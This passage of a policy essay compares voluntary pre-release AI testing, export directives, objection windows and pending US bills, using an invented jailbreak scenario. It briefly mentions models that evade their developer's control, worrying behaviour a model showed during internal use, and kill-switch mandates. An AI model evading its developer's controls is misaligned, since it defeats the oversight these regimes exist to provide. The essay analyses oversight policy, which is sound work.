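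Participation in voluntary testing is wide but incomplete, and Meta's position is unclear. Defenders can argue that the companies with CAISI agreements include the developers of the strongest American models, and that a weaker model adds little danger when better ones are already on sale. This argument holds as long as these companies keep their lead and keep consenting to tests. The British institute learned in September 2026 that consent can also end at a third party's request.

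Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, addresses the same weakness in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argues that only legislation can make them "a requirement of all companies".

### The case for keeping it voluntary

Part of the case for voluntary testing is that companies may share more with testers they invite than with inspectors they are required to admit. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes prototypes and unprotected models that no statute listed. Nobody could have drafted such a list in 2023, because the companies and the testers worked out what was useful as they went along. A company that must comply with a statute will ask its lawyers what the statute requires and may hand over only that.

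A legal objection window could also make companies less candid with testers. Anthropic gave testers a record of the known weaknesses in its safeguards. If a regulator could use that record to block a launch, the company would have a reason to record fewer weaknesses. UK AISI is not a regulator, which may help explain why engineers are willing to talk to it every day.

Drug law shows that companies can be candid with a regulator that has the power to object. A sponsor has to report its animal tests to an agency that can stop the trial, and an incomplete application is a ground for a hold. This works because FDA knows which studies to expect. An AI regulator could not yet be as sure that something was missing, so the worry that companies would withhold information is stronger for AI than for drugs. One remedy would be to keep the confidential research in an institute like UK AISI and give the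 power to object to a different body, although the companies would have to believe that the two were separate.

A bare objection window contains few detailed rules. It fixes the number of days and the procedure, and leaves the testers to decide what to look for. It therefore largely avoids a criticism made by Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said that the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with" and that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Freedman was criticising detailed rules, and he did so while endorsing the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would rely on independent verifiers.

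Companies also fear that voluntary testing may later become mandatory. In a comment on the June order, Sean Cooksey, managing director of the lobbying firm BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a minor win for the tech industry", but wrote that this fear about "a voluntary system" remained (BGR, 2026). A compulsory wait would also revive Trump's worry about America's lead over China.

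The hardest objection to answer is that the tests are not yet good enough to justify blocking a model. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which includes severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. It found that these rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". For example, a regulator that blocked a model over one of the small score differences in the 2024 joint tests would have been responding to random variation.

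*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report favours the approach of SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach produces evidence for later laws, but it is closer to bare notification than to an objection window because its main tools are disclosure and checking.

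Immature testing methods are a bigger problem for a law that requires every model to meet a numerical standard than for an objection window. With an objection window, the regulator would object only when it had found something specific, such as a working jailbreak, and would not have to certify that a model is safe. Successful attacks are also the results that testers can interpret most confidently. A regulator limited to such objections would miss some dangers, but it would seldom stop a model because of a measurement error.

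### What a law could require of the government

Much of the case for a statute concerns how officials treat developers. In 2026, the government dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI case by case and showed its framework mainly to the largest companies. A statute would apply the same trigger and number of days to every developer above the threshold.

Equal treatment would also ease the commercial pressure that Matt Clifford described in 2023. If a company's rivals must wait too, caution puts it at less of a disadvantage, although a company that finishes first still loses some of its lead.

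A 16 September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026) and signed by groups including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, acknowledges that the companies' recent promises of transparency were a step forward, but argues that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asks for government-set standards and compulsory independent audits. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

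A duty to give written reasons would have changed the dispute over Fable 5, in which Anthropic complained of getting only verbal evidence. This duty need not slow the response to an emergency, since the law can let officials act first and explain later, as the FDA may with drug trials.

Deadlines would bind the government as well as the company. In June 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew at the start how long it would have to wait. Both holds lasted less than 30 days, so the companies might have fared worse under a law. But a 30-day limit would let a company plan, which it cannot do when a restriction may last a week or half a year.

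A right to appeal matters because testers make mistakes and officials may have motives unrelated to safety. The administration was openly hostile to Anthropic for part of 2026. A company that can take its evidence to a judge or an independent panel has less need to stay on good terms with a particular cabinet secretary. This helps explain why Anthropic asked for a law after the government had shut down its product.

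A compulsory window might face a constitutional challenge if a court treated releasing a model as speech. Running it would also require far more staff than CAISI can afford.

### One invented launch under four sets of rules

Suppose a company plans to release a model to the public on 1 October, and government testers have had it since 1 September. On 26 September, they find a simple jailbreak that gets the model to break into a widely used hospital records system. The company needs until 17 October to retrain its filters, and the testers then need four days to confirm that the repair works. Waiting for both would delay the launch by 20 days, to 21 October.

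Under the 2024 agreements, the testers tell the company what they have found, and the company decides whether to wait until 21 October, launch on 1 October with a hasty patch, or launch that day with the fault unfixed. Launching early breaks no law, and the testers may spend the following weeks examining a product that is already in use. The company's reasons for waiting are its conscience, its reputation and the risk of being sued by a hospital.

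The June 2026 order gives the same result, provided the model is good enough at hacking to pass the secret threshold. The access period ends on 1 October because the company chose that date, and an alarming discovery does not extend it. The order does let the company give the model to selected hospitals and software makers on 1 October, so that they can repair the records system, and release it to everyone later.

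Suppose officials ask the company to wait, it refuses, and the Commerce Department issues an export-control directive. The letter arrives on 30 September and takes effect at once, forbidding access by foreign nationals without a licence. If the company cannot check its users' nationality, it has to cancel the launch. If it sells only to American firms that can screen their own staff, it may be able to launch on 1 October with the fault unrepaired. Whether the directive stops the launch therefore depends on who the customers are, even though the danger to hospitals is the same in both cases. The company finishes the repair on 17 October and the testers confirm it on 21 October, but the government may lift the controls the next day or in December.

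The company notified the regulator on 1 September, so under a 30-day objection window modelled on the one for drug trials, it may not release the model before 1 October. The regulator objects on 27 September, which extends the ban, and names the jailbreak and the records system in its notice. The company submits its repair on 17 October. The regulator has 30 days to respond, until 16 November, but can clear the model as soon as the testers finish on 21 October. In the worst case, the regulator uses all its time and delays the launch by 46 days.

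A window modelled on merger law would end differently. Before 1 October, the regulator would demand more information. The company would answer in full on 17 October, and the wait would end on 16 November. To stop the launch after that, the regulator would have to persuade a court.

The objection window is the only one of the four that both stops the launch on 1 October for every customer and limits how long the government can take to respond to the repair. But if the testers are wrong, it could cost the company weeks of sales. For example, the maker of the records system may have already fixed the flaw, so that the jailbreak works only on an old copy in the testers' laboratory. Under the agreements, the company would explain this and launch on time, whereas under the window it would first have to convince the regulator or win an appeal.

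Other facts change the comparison:

- **The company refuses access.** Under the agreements and the June order, it launches on 1 October and the testers never see the fault. The government could still send an export letter, but it would have to act on a rival's report or a guess. An objection window prevents the launch if the law treats access to the model as part of a complete notification, because the clock then never starts. If the law asks only for documents, the company can file them and run down the 30 days. The penalty matters too. At the rate for mergers, launching 30 days early would cost about $1.6 million, which a leading AI company might consider a reasonable price.
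- **The tester stays silent.** Whether the staff are overworked or have simply missed the jailbreak, the company may launch on 1 October under the agreements, the order and the objection window alike. The window has bought the regulator time that it did not use. An export directive already in force has the opposite effect, since the model stays restricted until somebody acts.
- **The company uses the model only internally.** The 2024 agreements describe access before and after public release, and the June order counts back from a release to partners, so neither sets a date for a model that never leaves the building. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but only with the developers' consent. An export letter could keep foreign employees away from the model, as the Fable 5 letter did, while their American colleagues went on using it. An objection window would apply only if the law made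 internal use a trigger.

Internal use should trigger its own objection window, because the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged while Anthropic's staff were using it. Drug law offers a precedent, since its 30-day wait comes before the first volunteer takes the drug, years before pharmacies sell it. The September letter to the Senate also calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

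### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three bills would replace at least part of the voluntary system. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The earlier Senate draft, from September, also included a power to block models but would have banned some state rules, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

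The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a licensing scheme, which is stricter than an objection window because a developer cannot launch if the regulator does not respond. In the invented example, the company could not launch on 1 October if the model had a known fault, if the company refused access, or if the tester never replied.

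The main danger of a licence for developers is that any staff shortage at the regulator would delay launches. Generic drug makers face the same problem when the FDA is late. If the regulator had to decide by a fixed date, and companies could enforce that deadline in court, much of the difference between a licence and an objection window would disappear. The approval applies to release, so it would not by itself cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

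Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This matches what happened with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released broadly only after officials had cleared it. But OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and a White House official denied at the time that any permission was required. The bill would turn this informal expectation into a legal duty that a court could examine.

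Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it would have independent organisations do the testing. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the original version with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. That version had six sponsors from both parties when the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

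The definitions in the July text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have mattered in the Fable 5 dispute. They cover the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. They exclude risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots). Anthropic had argued that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were already known and that other AI models could find them too. Under this text, the first argument might have helped Anthropic, but the second would not have. That limit seems right, because without it each company could excuse a dangerous skill by showing that its competitors' models had it too.

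The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs is sponsoring with the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, would change the most, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

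In the example, the evaluators would have been on site before the company's own staff began using the model, and might have found the jailbreak weeks earlier. The bill would also let CAISI hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Merger and drug laws have no close parallel, because they regulate the next step a company takes rather than its pace.

The sponsors' outline of 19 November promises "strong government oversight and due process", with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". How much the due process helps developers will depend on whether the final text gives them written reasons, a deadline for the government's answer and an independent appeal.

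Anthropic has circulated a narrower proposal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked draft, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would periodically examine a developer and its models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

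If the evaluators in the example completed their assessment on 26 September, the department would hear by 29 September, two days before launch. It would then have to show that break-ins at hospitals were likely to injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. It might be able to show this, but very unlikely in two days. Periodic evaluations also don't have to coincide with a launch.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible if the government is willing to stretch export law, since the letter against Fable 5 did not have to meet a threshold like the draft's. But a court might have struck down that letter, and a block under a statute written for the purpose would be easier to defend. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals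 "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with the period after release. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). An objection window cannot catch a fault discovered after launch, so an order to stop has to work on a model already in use. Such an order would not help with downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so an objection to that kind of model can be fully effective only before release.

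As of 4 December, Congress had passed none of these bills, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if it became law in March 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in September 2028. Only the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders would be available almost immediately. During those 18 months, the government could stop a model by law but would still depend largely on the developer's consent to test it first.
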